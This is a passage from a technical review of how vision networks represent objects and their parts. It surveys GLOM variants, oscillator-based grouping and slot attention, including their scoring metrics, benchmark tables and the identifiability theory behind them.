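The usual remedy for collapse, contrastive learning, pushes apart vectors that ought to differ. Many systems use it to make two crops of the same photograph agree and crops of different photographs disagree. Hinton points out that requiring two crops of the same photograph to agree makes no sense at the object level, because one may contain objects A and B and the other B and C. Training would require knowing which locations belong to the same object, which is what the network is supposed to learn. He hopes that collapse will be less of a problem if the network can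 select which other locations each one should resemble, because it can then achieve almost perfect agreement within separate islands.

### Attempts to build GLOM

*Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (Culp, Sabour and Hinton, 2022) describes a version of GLOM with two levels, one for ellipses and one for objects made of five ellipses, such as a face or a sheep. A single ellipse could be almost any part of either, so the network has to identify the object from how the ellipses are arranged. The network received the exact position, rotation and scale of each ellipse instead of pixels, and its training labels gave the correct identity and pose of every object.

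Culp and colleagues compared their network with an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it. With two objects present, their network's error in rebuilding the ellipses was about 80 times lower. With one object drawn from twenty random types, its error for the whole object was nearly 400 times lower. The autoencoder did worse even though it had the advantage of always receiving the parts in the same order. Their network failed the two-object task when the researchers switched attention off, so it relied on agreement between locations for that task. It could also correct one or two ellipses that the researchers had shifted or resized.

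Its results on new viewpoints were weaker. The researchers trained it on half of all possible rotations and tested it on the other half. It still recognised objects to some extent, but did worse the further the rotation was from those used in training. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare it with a transformer. That comparison matters because success at this kind of task may not depend on GLOM's design. Levi and van der Wilk's network, built from ordinary attention, later learned to assemble characters from supplied lines.

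Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, built the Agglomerator, which works from pixels. It averages the same four contributions, with a column for each 4-by-4-pixel patch, and learns from class labels. Sambugaro, Garau and colleagues (2024), in *Agglomerator++*, used the same bottom-up and top-down networks at every level, which helped cut the number of parameters from 72 million to 1.3 million. They first trained it to fill in scrambled patches, as Hinton had suggested. The table gives their error rates beside the lowest they list for any capsule network.

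| Dataset | Agglomerator | Agglomerator++ | Best capsule network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.40% |
| MNIST | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| FashionMNIST | 7.43% | 5.74% | 5.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.15% | 9.35% | 10.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.97% | 35.6% | 82.00% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, so the large improvement there suggests that GLOM handles a variety of objects better than capsules do. Both systems still made far more errors on CIFAR-100 than a large transformer trained on many more images, which had an error rate of 6.75%.

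The evidence for islands is much weaker than the evidence for accuracy. Both teams show example pictures in which neighbouring patches agree little at the lowest level, then form several groups at the middle levels and about two islands at the top, one for the object and one for the background. Neither team measured whether the middle groups match parts that people would mark. The Agglomerator++ pictures also come from a version with a simpler first stage, which makes the islands easier to see. However, without the usual first stage, the error on CIFAR-10 is 16.91%.

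Accuracy can't replace the missing measurement. When Garau and colleagues removed attention from the Agglomerator, its error on CIFAR-10 after a short training run went from 12.8% to 12.7%, yet they say attention is key to the islands. In Agglomerator++, removing attention raised the error to 13.99%. Removing the reward for agreement raised it only to 9.57%, and Sambugaro and colleagues say that removing the reward mainly affected the islands. A network can evidently classify these images about as well with poor islands as with good ones.

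*Asynchronous Perception Machine for Test Time Training* (Modi and Rawat, 2024) kept the columns but removed communication between them. The machine compresses the image into one vector, copies that vector to every location, adds a code for the position, and passes each copy through the same small network. This follows Hinton's suggestion that a percept is a field, meaning one function can give the right value at any location.

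For each test image, the machine starts from random weights and learns to match a summary of that image produced by a large pretrained "teacher" network. With the strongest teacher, it classified 84.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.6% for the teacher alone. The evidence for a hierarchy is a series of plots for a single image, in which large clusters of features break into smaller ones over 250 rounds of training. But the plots use t-SNE, which flattens data into two dimensions and can make clusters look more distinct than they are. The machine also has only one set of features per location at any moment, so a viewer would have to compare different stages of training to see a tree.

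### Relative phase

Two years later, the same researchers (Modi and Rawat, 2026) reported in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* that this machine's internal representations collapsed badly when they trained it for ordinary classification, and that attempts to label every pixel failed. The design also collapsed when they tried to represent several levels at once. In their example, this can happen when a network computes the face vector by averaging the nose vectors below it. The face and the nose then end up with the same vector, and the two levels are no longer distinct.

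Modi and Rawat's remedy is to store the relation between a part and its whole in the angle between their vectors, which they call relative phase. Suppose the lip's vector points at 10° and the face's at 40°. If they later point at 100° and 130°, the angle between them is still 30°. Modi and Rawat call this fixed angle a canonical lock. An angle of zero would mean the levels had collapsed. To avoid this, they pass the part vectors through a network that changes them before they reach the next level.

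In a small demonstration with one whole and three parts, the part vectors settled at right angles to the whole's vector after about 30 steps, or about 60 when all four vectors started out identical. Modi and Rawat acknowledge the objection that random vectors with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and reply that one can program a network to reach any angle. But a part at right angles to its own whole will usually be at nearly right angles to every other whole too, so this angle can't show which whole the part belongs to. Their system gets that information from the location, as GLOM does.

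Modi and Rawat also show a five-level parse of a face. The finest level has eleven classes, including each eyebrow, each eye and the nose. Higher levels merge these until only face and background remain. For one face, accuracy from the finest level to the coarsest was 91.9%, 90.0%, 91.6%, 96.9% and 98.2%. They leave their full quantitative results to a later paper.

Even with good results on many faces, this test would provide little evidence for GLOM's main claim, because the network learned all five levels from labels and the tree of classes is the same for every face. Once a network has labelled a pixel "left eye" at the finest level, a lookup table can supply "eyes", "upper face" and "face". A better test would use objects whose trees differ and train the network without labels for the higher levels.

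### Grouping by synchrony

Modi and Rawat's use of phase draws on binding by synchrony, the older idea of neurons firing in step. Several recent systems make this easier to train by giving each artificial neuron a direction as well as a strength. Löwe and colleagues introduced one of these, rotating features, in 2023 as an alternative to slots. The strength shows whether a feature is present, and the direction shows which object it belongs to. If an image contained a red square and a blue circle, the features for "red" and "square" would point one way, and those for "blue" and "circle" another.

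Rotating features learn these directions during training. In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), Miyato and colleagues instead let neurons pull one another into line while the network processes an image. They adapted the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how oscillators fall into step. In its simplest form, the phase ψᵢ of each oscillator changes at the rate

dψᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (J/n) Σⱼ sin(ψⱼ − ψᵢ),

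where ωᵢ is its natural speed, J is the strength of the coupling and n is the number of oscillators. If two oscillators with the same natural speed are at 10° and 70°, the first speeds up and the second slows down until they meet. Miyato and colleagues extended this to directions in more dimensions, and their connections can also push neurons into opposite directions. They report that the network was competitive with slot-based models at discovering objects.

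Oscillating neurons could also be relevant to Hinton's point that a network's weights can't change from one image to the next. In *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025) coupled oscillating neurons to ordinary ones in a model of associative memory, and showed that the oscillators can act as a correction to the weights between the ordinary neurons. This is a mathematical result about one type of network, and it doesn't show that such a network would find parts.

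Synchrony gives a flat grouping, because two neurons are either in step or not. Degrees of synchrony could in principle represent nested groups. Suppose the phases are 0° for the nostril, 10° for the tip of the nose, 60° for the upper lip and 70° for the lower lip. Grouping neurons within 5° of each other gives four groups. A limit of 20° gives a nose and a mouth, and a limit of 90° gives one face. But something would have to set those limits, and training would have to keep the gaps in the right proportions. Miyato and colleagues compared their network with slots on discovering whole objects, a task that requires neither.

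Attention can produce a similar sequence. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), when attention strongly favours similar vectors, several clusters can last through many layers before they merge. A record of which clusters merged, and in what order, would be a tree. However, this tree would match the parts of a face only if the nostril joined the tip of the nose before either joined the mouth, and averaging alone does not ensure that order.

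The Krause synchronization transformers of Liu and colleagues (2026) restrict attention in a way that, according to Modi and Rawat, appears to encourage clusters. Modi and Rawat use the same principle in their own system, where each location aligns with its most dominant neighbours instead of averaging over all of them. This should help keep islands at the same level separate, but it doesn't nest one island inside another. For nesting, their system relies on GLOM's separate vectors for each level and its networks that predict one level from the next.

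## How does slot attention divide a scene, and how well?

GLOM gives every location in an image its own vectors, and an object is a group of locations whose vectors agree. Slot attention instead starts with a few vectors called slots, each meant to hold one object. The slots compete for locations. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. It is now the leading approach in object-centric learning, which trains a network to represent a scene as a set of separate objects, usually without labels.

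### The algorithm

An ordinary vision network first turns the image into a list of feature vectors, one for each location. Slot attention then condenses them into a smaller number of slots:

1. Starting slots: draw each slot at random from the same bell curve, whose mean and spread the network has learned.
2. Scores: Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D, where xᵢ is a feature, sⱼ is a slot, k and q are learned linear transformations, and D is the length of the vectors they produce.
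3. Competition: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ). The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each feature add up to 1.
4. Weighted mean: uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼv(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, where v is a third learned transformation.
5. Update: a gated recurrent unit, which is a small learned network that mixes new information into a stored vector, combines uⱼ with the slot's previous value.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat, normally for three rounds.

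Suppose two features come from a saw, both (2, 0), and a third comes from a hammer, (0, 2). Slot A happens to start at (2, 0) and slot B at (1, 0), so both resemble the saw. If we leave out the learned transformations and the division by √D, slot A's scores for the three features are 4, 4 and 0, and slot B's are 2, 2 and 0. The table shows one round of slot attention, then the same round with attention normalised over the inputs, as in an ordinary transformer.

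| | Saw, first feature | Saw, second feature | Hammer | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over slots: A | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | (1.56, 0.44) |
| Over slots: B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | (0.65, 1.35) |
| Over inputs: A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | (1.98, 0.02) |
| Over inputs: B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | (1.87, 0.13) |

In slot attention, slot A takes most of the saw. The slots split the hammer evenly, but the hammer makes up 0.50 of slot B's total of 0.74, so slot B moves towards it. If each mean replaced the old slot, slot B's share of the hammer would rise to 0.86 in the second round and 0.94 in the third.

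With attention normalised over the inputs, slot A's attention to the saw has no effect on slot B. Both slots move towards the saw, and after another round they are almost identical, at (1.98, 0.02) and (1.97, 0.03), and neither represents the hammer.

Competition could leave a slot with almost no input, as it does with some capsules. Step 4 therefore divides by the total of the slot's shares, so that even a slot with small shares gets a full-sized average. Locatello and colleagues report that the method was more stable with this average than with a plain sum.

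Slot attention closely resembles soft k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means assigns each data point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. The soft version divides each point among the centres. In slot attention, the slots are the centres, but learned transformations determine which features count as similar, and a learned update replaces the mean.

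The slots are also interchangeable. Their starting values are drawn from the same bell curve and they share all their weights, so swapping two starting slots only swaps the two results. Any slot can hold any object, unlike a capsule, so one can add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a network with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, and it still separated objects well with eleven slots and up to ten objects. The drawback is that the factory inspector can't know in advance which slot will hold the saw.

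Locatello and colleagues trained the network without labels by having it redraw the image. For each slot, a decoder copies the slot to every location on a grid, adds a code for the position, and produces a colour and a mask value for each pixel. A softmax then turns the slots' mask values at each pixel into shares. If slot A predicts a brightness of 0.9 with a share of 0.8, and slot B predicts 0.4 with a share of 0.2, the redrawn pixel has a brightness of 0.80. Training reduces the error in the redrawn image but doesn't directly reward finding objects, so the method relies on whole objects being easier to describe in one slot than scattered pieces are.

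Slot attention produces a flat list of slots. A saw's guard might share a slot with the saw or have its own, but either way the algorithm doesn't record that the guard is part of the saw. Two-level slot models try to add that relation, so far with little success.

### Scoring a division

Researchers usually judge slots by their masks, meaning the pixels that each slot covers. One common score, the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI), looks at pairs of pixels and ignores the background. Let n be the number of pairs, T the number that belong together in the correct answer, P the number that the network puts together, and S the number that are together in both. The agreement expected by chance is E = TP/n, and the score is

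(S − E) / ((T + P)/2 − E).

A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one about 0. Suppose a saw and a hammer cover four pixels each, and one slot takes the whole saw plus one pixel of the hammer. Then n = 28, T = 12, P = 13 and S = 9, and the score is 0.49.

The other common score, mean best overlap (mBO), compares masks directly. For each real object's mask, it finds the predicted mask with the highest intersection over union, which is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. It then averages these values over the objects. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is stricter because each predicted mask can be matched to only one object.

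FG-ARI and mBO can differ widely. If two slots separate the saw and hammer perfectly but each also takes half of a 12-pixel background, FG-ARI is 1. Each mask then has ten pixels, only four of them on the object, so mBO is 0.40. *QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves FG-ARI out of its comparisons because the score ignores the background and is insensitive to boundary quality.

Researchers calculate mBO both by class and by individual object. If one slot exactly covers two saws of equal size, it scores 1 by class but 0.5 by object. An inspector who needs to know which of two saws has the guard should look at the score by object.

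### From toy scenes to photographs

The first tests used simple computer-generated images. Slot attention had an FG-ARI of 98.8% on CLEVR6 (images of up to six plain solids), 91.3% on flat shapes, and 99.5% on Tetris-like pieces. The best earlier systems scored 98.8%, 90.4% and 99.2%, so the main improvement was in training time. Slot attention took about 24 hours to train on CLEVR6, compared with seven days for one of those systems.

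The 99.5% score excludes one of five training runs, in which the network divided the images into stripes. A network trained on a greyscale version of CLEVR6 still scored 98.5%, so colour was not essential, but the score fell to 69.4% with white shapes on a black background. Locatello and colleagues also trained a network only to list each object's properties. Its attention masks scored 78.0% on scenes of up to ten objects, although its training labels included no masks.

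Photographs proved much harder. According to *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026), models that redraw pixels often wasted capacity on fine visual noise. DINOSAUR, a system from 2023, instead uses its slots to rebuild the features of DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. These features tend to be similar across an object even where its colours vary, so one slot can more easily account for the whole object.

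Most later systems build on this. SPOT (2024) trains a second model to imitate the first model's masks, and a 2025 version also learns to tell foreground from background. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) applies slot attention to the last four layers of DINO and merges the results. SPOT with this addition is called SPOT-M. The table gives mBO percentages on COCO, which contains cluttered everyday photographs, and PASCAL VOC, whose photographs usually have only a few prominent objects.

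| System | COCO, by class | COCO, by object | VOC, by class | VOC, by object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention (2020) | 19.2 | 17.2 | 24.9 | 24.6 |
| DINOSAUR (2023) | 39.7 | 31.6 | 51.2 | 44.0 |
| SPOT (2024) | 44.3 | 34.7 | 55.3 | 48.1 |
| SPOT with foreground training (2025) | 45.3 | 35.7 | 56.5 | 49.3 |
| SPOT-M (2026) | 45.5 | 34.8 | 59.8 | 51.3 |
| QASA (2026) | 45.5 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 49.7 |

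Small differences between the last two rows mean little, because Bock and colleagues report the better of two sets of masks while Ouyang and colleagues use only one. But rebuilding DINO features nearly doubled the per-object score on COCO, and three years of further work added about five points. The best mask for a typical object in COCO still overlaps it by little more than a third.

Every system scores higher when graded by class than by object. Bock and colleagues say that slot models tend to put several objects of one class, such as a group of people, into a single slot. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which uses slots to predict how a scene will change, also warns that slots are not guaranteed to match physical objects. If two saws on a bench share a slot, the network still has to work out which saw has the guard. This is the binding problem, which slots were supposed to solve.

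Another difficulty is that most systems use the same number of slots for every image, usually seven on COCO. QASA provides up to 33 slots on COCO and selects among them during training. It defines a slot's quality as the fraction of the slot's attention that falls on features where that slot has the largest share. In the second round of the saw example, slot A has shares of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.14, so its quality is 1.72/1.86, or about 0.93. Slot B, with 0.14, 0.14 and 0.86, has a quality of 0.76. QASA adds slots in order of quality until they cover 80% of the image, skipping those that mostly repeat what earlier ones cover. The number of slots also affects whether a network treats the car as one object or separates out the wheel.

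### Is a good mask enough?

General segmentation models, which outline the objects in an image without naming them, produce much better masks than slots do. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, which are sets of computer-generated scenes of scanned real objects. Each scene has 3 to 10 objects in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. The scores are percentages.

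| Model | MOVi-C, FG-ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR (slots) | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR (slots) | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (segmentation) | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (segmentation) | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Neither segmentation model had trained on these datasets. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that powerful segmentation models can largely solve the problem of dividing a scene into objects. However, HQES learned from 151,000 images with outlined objects, whereas slots are meant to find objects without such labels. This difference matters to anyone studying how a network could discover objects by itself, but much less to an inspector who only needs good masks.

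A stronger objection is that a mask is not yet a representation, because it shows which pixels the saw covers but not that the object is a saw or that its blade is bare. To address this, Rubinstein and colleagues apply each mask to the image and pass the result through an image encoder. They then choose the mask most likely to show the main object and classify what it shows. On one set of images with misleading backgrounds, this method was right 78.5% of the time with masks from HQES and 71.5% with masks from FT-DINOSAUR. They acknowledge that choosing the right mask is still difficult. One of their two methods for choosing it uses the correct label, so it can show how useful the masks might be but would not work in practice.

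*Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) also treats the two problems separately, taking masks as given during training and learning to represent the objects inside them. It reports that no system has yet learned to do both together from scratch on natural images. Systems such as DINOSAUR divide photographs well only because they start from an encoder trained on millions of images, so their results aren't due to slot attention alone.

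Better masks also don't guarantee more useful slots. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, connected slot models to language models and tested them with questions about photographs. FT-DINOSAUR had better masks than DINOSAURv2 (a version of DINOSAUR built on the newer DINOv2 encoder), with an mIoU of 34.5% against 27.3%. But on a standard test, FT-DINOSAUR answered 61.0% of questions correctly and DINOSAURv2 answered 63.8%. Across four models, the rank correlation between mask quality and answer accuracy was −0.2, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

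Slots hold a lot of information in few vectors. With a larger language model, the best slot system correctly answered 69.9% of the questions using seven vectors, while DINOv2 answered 74.9% using 196. When random noise replaced the image, accuracy was 45.8%.

More worrying for an overseer, correct answers often seem to depend on slots that overlap little with the relevant objects. Locatello and colleagues had suggested that people could inspect a network's attention masks to understand its predictions. Singh and colleagues devised a score that counts a correct answer only to the extent that the slots with the most influence on it overlap the relevant objects. Models that answered 64–71% of questions correctly scored only 12–16%. A model could therefore have a neat mask for the guard and still base its answer about the guard on other slots. Measuring influence differently lowered the scores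 by about a third, but neither method suggests that the masks reliably explain the answers.

*Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, tested masks and representations separately. It kept the masks from FT-DINOSAUR but replaced each slot with the average of the DINOv2 features under its mask. A simple classifier then named the object correctly 61.2% of the time, compared with 49.1% from the original slots. Answers to questions about images also improved. When both models used averages instead of slots, FT-DINOSAUR's better masks led to better answers than DINOSAURv2's, so masks do matter when the representations are equally good.

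Dey and colleagues attribute the loss to the way slots encode information. However, replacing the slots of DINOSAURv2 with averages barely changed how often the classifier named the object correctly (62.8% in both cases). FT-DINOSAUR also retrains its image encoder on the relatively small COCO dataset, which Singh and colleagues suggest may harm what the encoder learned earlier. This retraining, rather than slot attention, could explain much of the loss in FT-DINOSAUR.

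### New combinations

Supporters have long argued that slots should help a network handle new combinations of familiar properties, such as a blue cube when it has seen only red cubes and blue spheres. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* with three kinds of computer-generated scene: textured solids in the style of CLEVRTex, vehicles in the style of Super-CLEVR, and scanned objects in the style of MOVi-C.

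Objects in the CLEVRTex scenes are defined by their shape, size and material, with 192 possible combinations. Kapl and colleagues reserved 20% of these for the test and trained on 80% of them in the easy setting, 40% in the medium setting and 20% in the hard one. They used the same proportions for MOVi-C, but for Super-CLEVR they had to use 10%, 5% and 1% to make the task difficult. Each training set had 40,000 images, with about 42 questions per image.

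A small transformer answered the questions from either the 256 patch vectors of DINOv2 or the seven slots of DINOSAURv2. The table shows how many percentage points the slots gained or lost relative to the patch vectors on the reserved combinations.

| Scenes | Layers in the answering model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 2 | +7.0 | +12.3 | +5.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | 2 | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
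| MOVi-C | 2 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| CLEVRTex | 5 | −2.9 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR | 5 | −3.5 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C | 5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

With a two-layer answering model, slots did better than patch vectors in all but one case. With a five-layer model, patch vectors did better in every easy setting, and the two were practically tied in the hard ones. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalise better when data, variety or computing power is limited, which fits these results. Their broader claim that slots are superior in harder settings depends mostly on the results from the two-layer model.

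The patch vectors needed more resources to do as well as the slots. In the easy Super-CLEVR setting, they needed 1.5 times the computation to match the slots and three times to score 3.5 points higher. In the easy MOVi-C setting, they outperformed the slots only with the larger answering model and all 40,000 images.

The learned parts of slot attention contribute something beyond reducing the number of vectors. When Kapl and colleagues used k-means to reduce the DINOv2 features to seven clusters, accuracy in the easy CLEVRTex setting fell by 16.5 points with the smaller answering model, whereas slots raised it by 7.0 points. Some of the benefit may come from training data, since the slot models were trained on images from each dataset and DINOv2 was not.

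Kapl and colleagues gave the answering model the true properties of every object in place of the image. The model reached almost 100% on new combinations in the easy CLEVRTex setting but struggled to reach 80% in the hard one. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in learning to use the properties, and a better division of the scene would not remove it.

On photographs, patch vectors have done better than slots. Singh and colleagues tested whether models could tell a correct caption from an incorrect one, such as one with two attributes swapped. DINOv2's patch vectors were right 88.1% of the time and the best slot system 83.2%. Dey and colleagues found that patch vectors beat slots on nearly every test. The gap was widest at locating an object from a description, where DINOv2 scored 67.4% with one language model and the best slot system scored 45.1%. Larger language models generally gained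 more from patch vectors than from slots.

These results are compatible with those of Kapl and colleagues. Slots partly separate objects in advance, which helps most when the model that uses them is small or was trained on few examples. A large language model can do more of the separation itself, and it benefits from details that the slots have discarded. One of the few exceptions in the tests by Dey and colleagues fits this account. With the smallest language model, at half a billion parameters, two of the three slot systems built on DINOv2 beat its patch vectors on a test of spatial and visual questions, but with the seven-billion-parameter version all three scored below them.

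## What decides whether a network stops at the wheel or at the car?

*Light Cones For Vision* (2026) points out that slots are interchangeable, so they treat a car and its wheel the same way. Whether the wheel gets its own slot or shares one with the car depends on granularity, the level of detail at which something is divided. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues give the example of a chair, which can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or many small surfaces and edges. They argue that training a network to rebuild its input doesn't single out any of these divisions.

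Suppose an image has ten patches, each described by one number. Four patches of road have the value 0, four of car body have 8, and two of wheel have 10. If the network has two slots that can each store one number, it does best by storing 0 for the road and 8.67 for the whole car, which leaves a total squared error of 5.33. With a third slot, it can store separate values for the wheel and the body, and the error drops to zero. In real images, features also vary within each part, so a fourth slot could separate the tyre from the hub, and so on.

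Real decoders can also produce different features at different positions from the same slot, so a slot with enough capacity could rebuild the whole car exactly. The error would then be the same with one slot or two, and training would not favor either.

### Changing the number of slots

Whether a network stops at the wheel or at the car often depends on how many slots it has. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) tested SlotContrast, a slot model for video, on MOVi-C. Going from 11 slots to 15 lowered its FG-ARI from 69.3 to 61.8, because the extra slots split single objects into pieces. The paper's own method, which discourages redundant slots, still scored 74.8 with 15 slots.

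Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues increased the number of slots in DINOSAUR from 7 to 35. On COCO photographs, FG-ARI fell from 39.9 to 20.3. But on PACO, a dataset in which people outlined both objects and their parts, the same change raised the overlap with whole objects (mBO) from 18.2 to 23.1, perhaps because many of the objects in PACO are small. The right number of slots depends on which outlines are treated as correct.

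Several recent systems adjust the number of slots for each image. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps a learned list of 512 prototypes, which are typical slot vectors. After a first round of slot attention, the system matches each slot to its nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps only one of those slots and runs slot attention again. This should help when a train is split across three slots that all resemble the same prototype. But it might also put two similar saws in one slot because they match the same prototype, or leave a wheel and a car door in separate slots because they match different ones.

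Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, merge slots that attend to the same places. If p and q are two slots' shares of each patch, their overlap is

Σ pq / Σ (p + q − pq).

Two slots that each take half of every patch of a car have an overlap of 1/3, the highest possible value, since the shares of a patch add up to at most 1. The system merges the pair with the highest overlap, then repeats until no pair exceeds a threshold. Adding this merging step to DINOSAUR during training raised mBO by object on PASCAL VOC from 44.0% to 47.8%. But the method only removes confused divisions of the car. If one slot holds exactly the wheel and another exactly the body, their overlap is zero, so they stay separate.

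The scores are also biased towards a particular granularity. Merging doubled FG-ARI on MOVi-E, from 32.2 to 64.1, but Chatzisavvas and colleagues leave this score out of their main comparison because it favours coarse divisions. Suppose a scene has a saw and a drill of eight pixels each and a screw of one pixel. FG-ARI is 0.88 if one slot takes both the saw and the screw, but only 0.75 if two slots take half the saw each. An inspector looking for a small guard would probably consider the first mistake worse. Ouyang and colleagues report a similar bias in earlier systems with adaptive slot numbers, which often favoured prominent objects over fine structure.

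### What the theory guarantees

If the training objective leaves the choice open, extra assumptions have to settle it. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, worked out one set of assumptions under which a network must find the right objects without labels. They suppose that some fixed function produces each image from a list of true slots, one for each object, and that this function has two properties:

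- Compositionality. Each pixel depends on at most one true slot.
- Irreducibility. However one divides an object's pixels into two groups, S₁ and S₂, the groups share information. Formally, rank(J₁₂) < rank(J₁) + rank(J₂), where each J is a matrix of how the pixels in S₁, S₂ or both together respond to small changes in the slot. The rank counts the independent ways in which those pixels can change.

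When a car moves, its body and wheel move together, but the wheel can also turn. The body's pixels can therefore change in one way and the wheel's in two. Together they can change in only two ways, which is less than 1 + 2, so the body and the wheel belong to one object. If the wheel comes off and rolls away, it has its own position, so the total becomes three. That equals 1 + 2, so the wheel is now a separate object.

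The theorem covers any network that loses no information about the image and whose decoder satisfies compositionality. In such a network, each slot must contain all the information about exactly one true object and none about the others, although the order of the slots and the way they encode the objects can differ. The theorem holds even when objects tend to appear together, such as a coffee cup and a table.

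In the car example, the theorem implies that the network stops at the car. Separate slots for the body and the wheel would both have to store the car's position, which takes three numbers where two are enough, and the theorem assumes that the network has no spare capacity. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which requires someone to have already given the network the right number of slots, of the right size. Practical slot models usually have more capacity than they need.

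The theorem also excludes hierarchies. If the wheel had its own slot and the car's slot also covered it, the wheel's pixels would depend on two slots, which would violate compositionality. Brady and colleagues leave part-whole hierarchies to future work and expect that compositionality would have to change to allow them. Reflections and see-through objects also violate compositionality.

*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady et al., 2023) extended the guarantee to new combinations of objects. Three conditions are together enough for it to hold. The training images must show every state of each object, though they need not show every combination. The decoder must draw each slot separately and add up the results. The encoder must recover the right slots from images that the decoder makes by mixing slots from different pictures.

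In a test on images of two simple shapes, ordinary slot attention recovered the objects' properties almost perfectly for familiar combinations (R² = 0.99, where 1 is perfect) but less well for new ones (0.81). With both conditions and fixed starting slots, the score for new combinations rose to 0.94. The result concerns objects that don't affect each other's appearance, so it doesn't bear on parts, which usually do.

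A later principle allows slots to interact. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. Moving only the front half of a car would break the car, whereas moving the whole car leaves the street unchanged. The paper measures complexity by order. At order 0, two properties never affect the same pixel. At order 1, they can affect the same pixel, but their effects only add, as in z₁ + z₂. At order 2, one property can change the effect of the other, as in z₁z₂, but not in more complex ways such as z₁²z₂.

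Brady and colleagues assume that, for some number n, interactions between slots never exceed order n, while splitting any slot in two would cut an interaction of an order higher than n. They prove that, for n = 0, 1 or 2 and under some technical conditions, a network that obeys the same limit recovers the true slots. The 2023 theorem is the case n = 0.

Whether this selects a level depends on n. Suppose a scene contains three kinds of interaction:

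| Properties that interact | Order |
|---|---|
| Two properties within the wheel, within the body or within the road | 3 |
| One of the wheel and one of the body | 2 |
| One of the car and one of the road | 1 |

The slots are wheel, body and road when n = 2, and car and road when n = 1. Both divisions can satisfy the principle, so it describes what the levels of a hierarchy might have in common but doesn't determine which level a network learns. According to the 2024 paper, n is generally unknown. Its training method instead minimizes interactions between slots, which in this example would favour the car. On simple images, a transformer trained this way separated objects about as well as slot attention did, but the experiments covered only whole objects and left object parts for later work.

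### Building in two levels

One response is to stop choosing and give the network both levels. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues built two such models on frozen DINOv2 features:

- Top-down. Slot attention first finds 7 objects. A second round then runs inside each object's region and divides it into 4 parts, which makes 28 part slots.
- Bottom-up. Slot attention first finds 32 parts. A second round takes those part slots as its input and groups them into 7 objects.

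Both models learned without labels, by reconstructing DINOv2 features at each level. The designers still set the granularity by hand, so the top-down model has four part slots whether the object is a bicycle or a plate.

The researchers then connected the slots to a language model and trained it to caption COCO photographs and answer GQA's questions about photographs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote.

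| Input to the language model | Captions, CIDEr | Questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flat model, 7 slots | 99.34 | 47.45 |
| Flat model, 35 slots | 99.21 | 48.09 |
| Top-down, 7 objects | 99.38 | 47.65 |
| Top-down, 28 parts | 100.16 | 48.63 |
| Top-down, both levels | 99.85 | 48.41 |
| Bottom-up, 7 objects | 98.74 | 47.18 |
| Bottom-up, 32 parts | 97.40 | 47.52 |
| Bottom-up, both levels | 97.19 | 47.46 |
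| DINOv2 patches, no slots | 104.06 | 49.28 |

The top-down model's lead in captioning is about the size of the variation between training runs. Its lead in question answering is clearer, but most of it comes from having more slots. With both levels, the top-down model scored 0.96 points higher than a flat model with seven slots, while a flat model with 35 slots scored 0.64 points higher. With two newer image encoders, the top-down model gained between two and three points, and extra flat slots also recovered most of that gain. Plain patches again beat every slot model.

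The language model didn't clearly benefit from being given parts and objects together, either. With DINOv2, the top-down part slots did slightly better alone than with the object slots added. Slots can be useful at two levels without forming a hierarchy, so the researchers also compared the slots with outlines that people had drawn.

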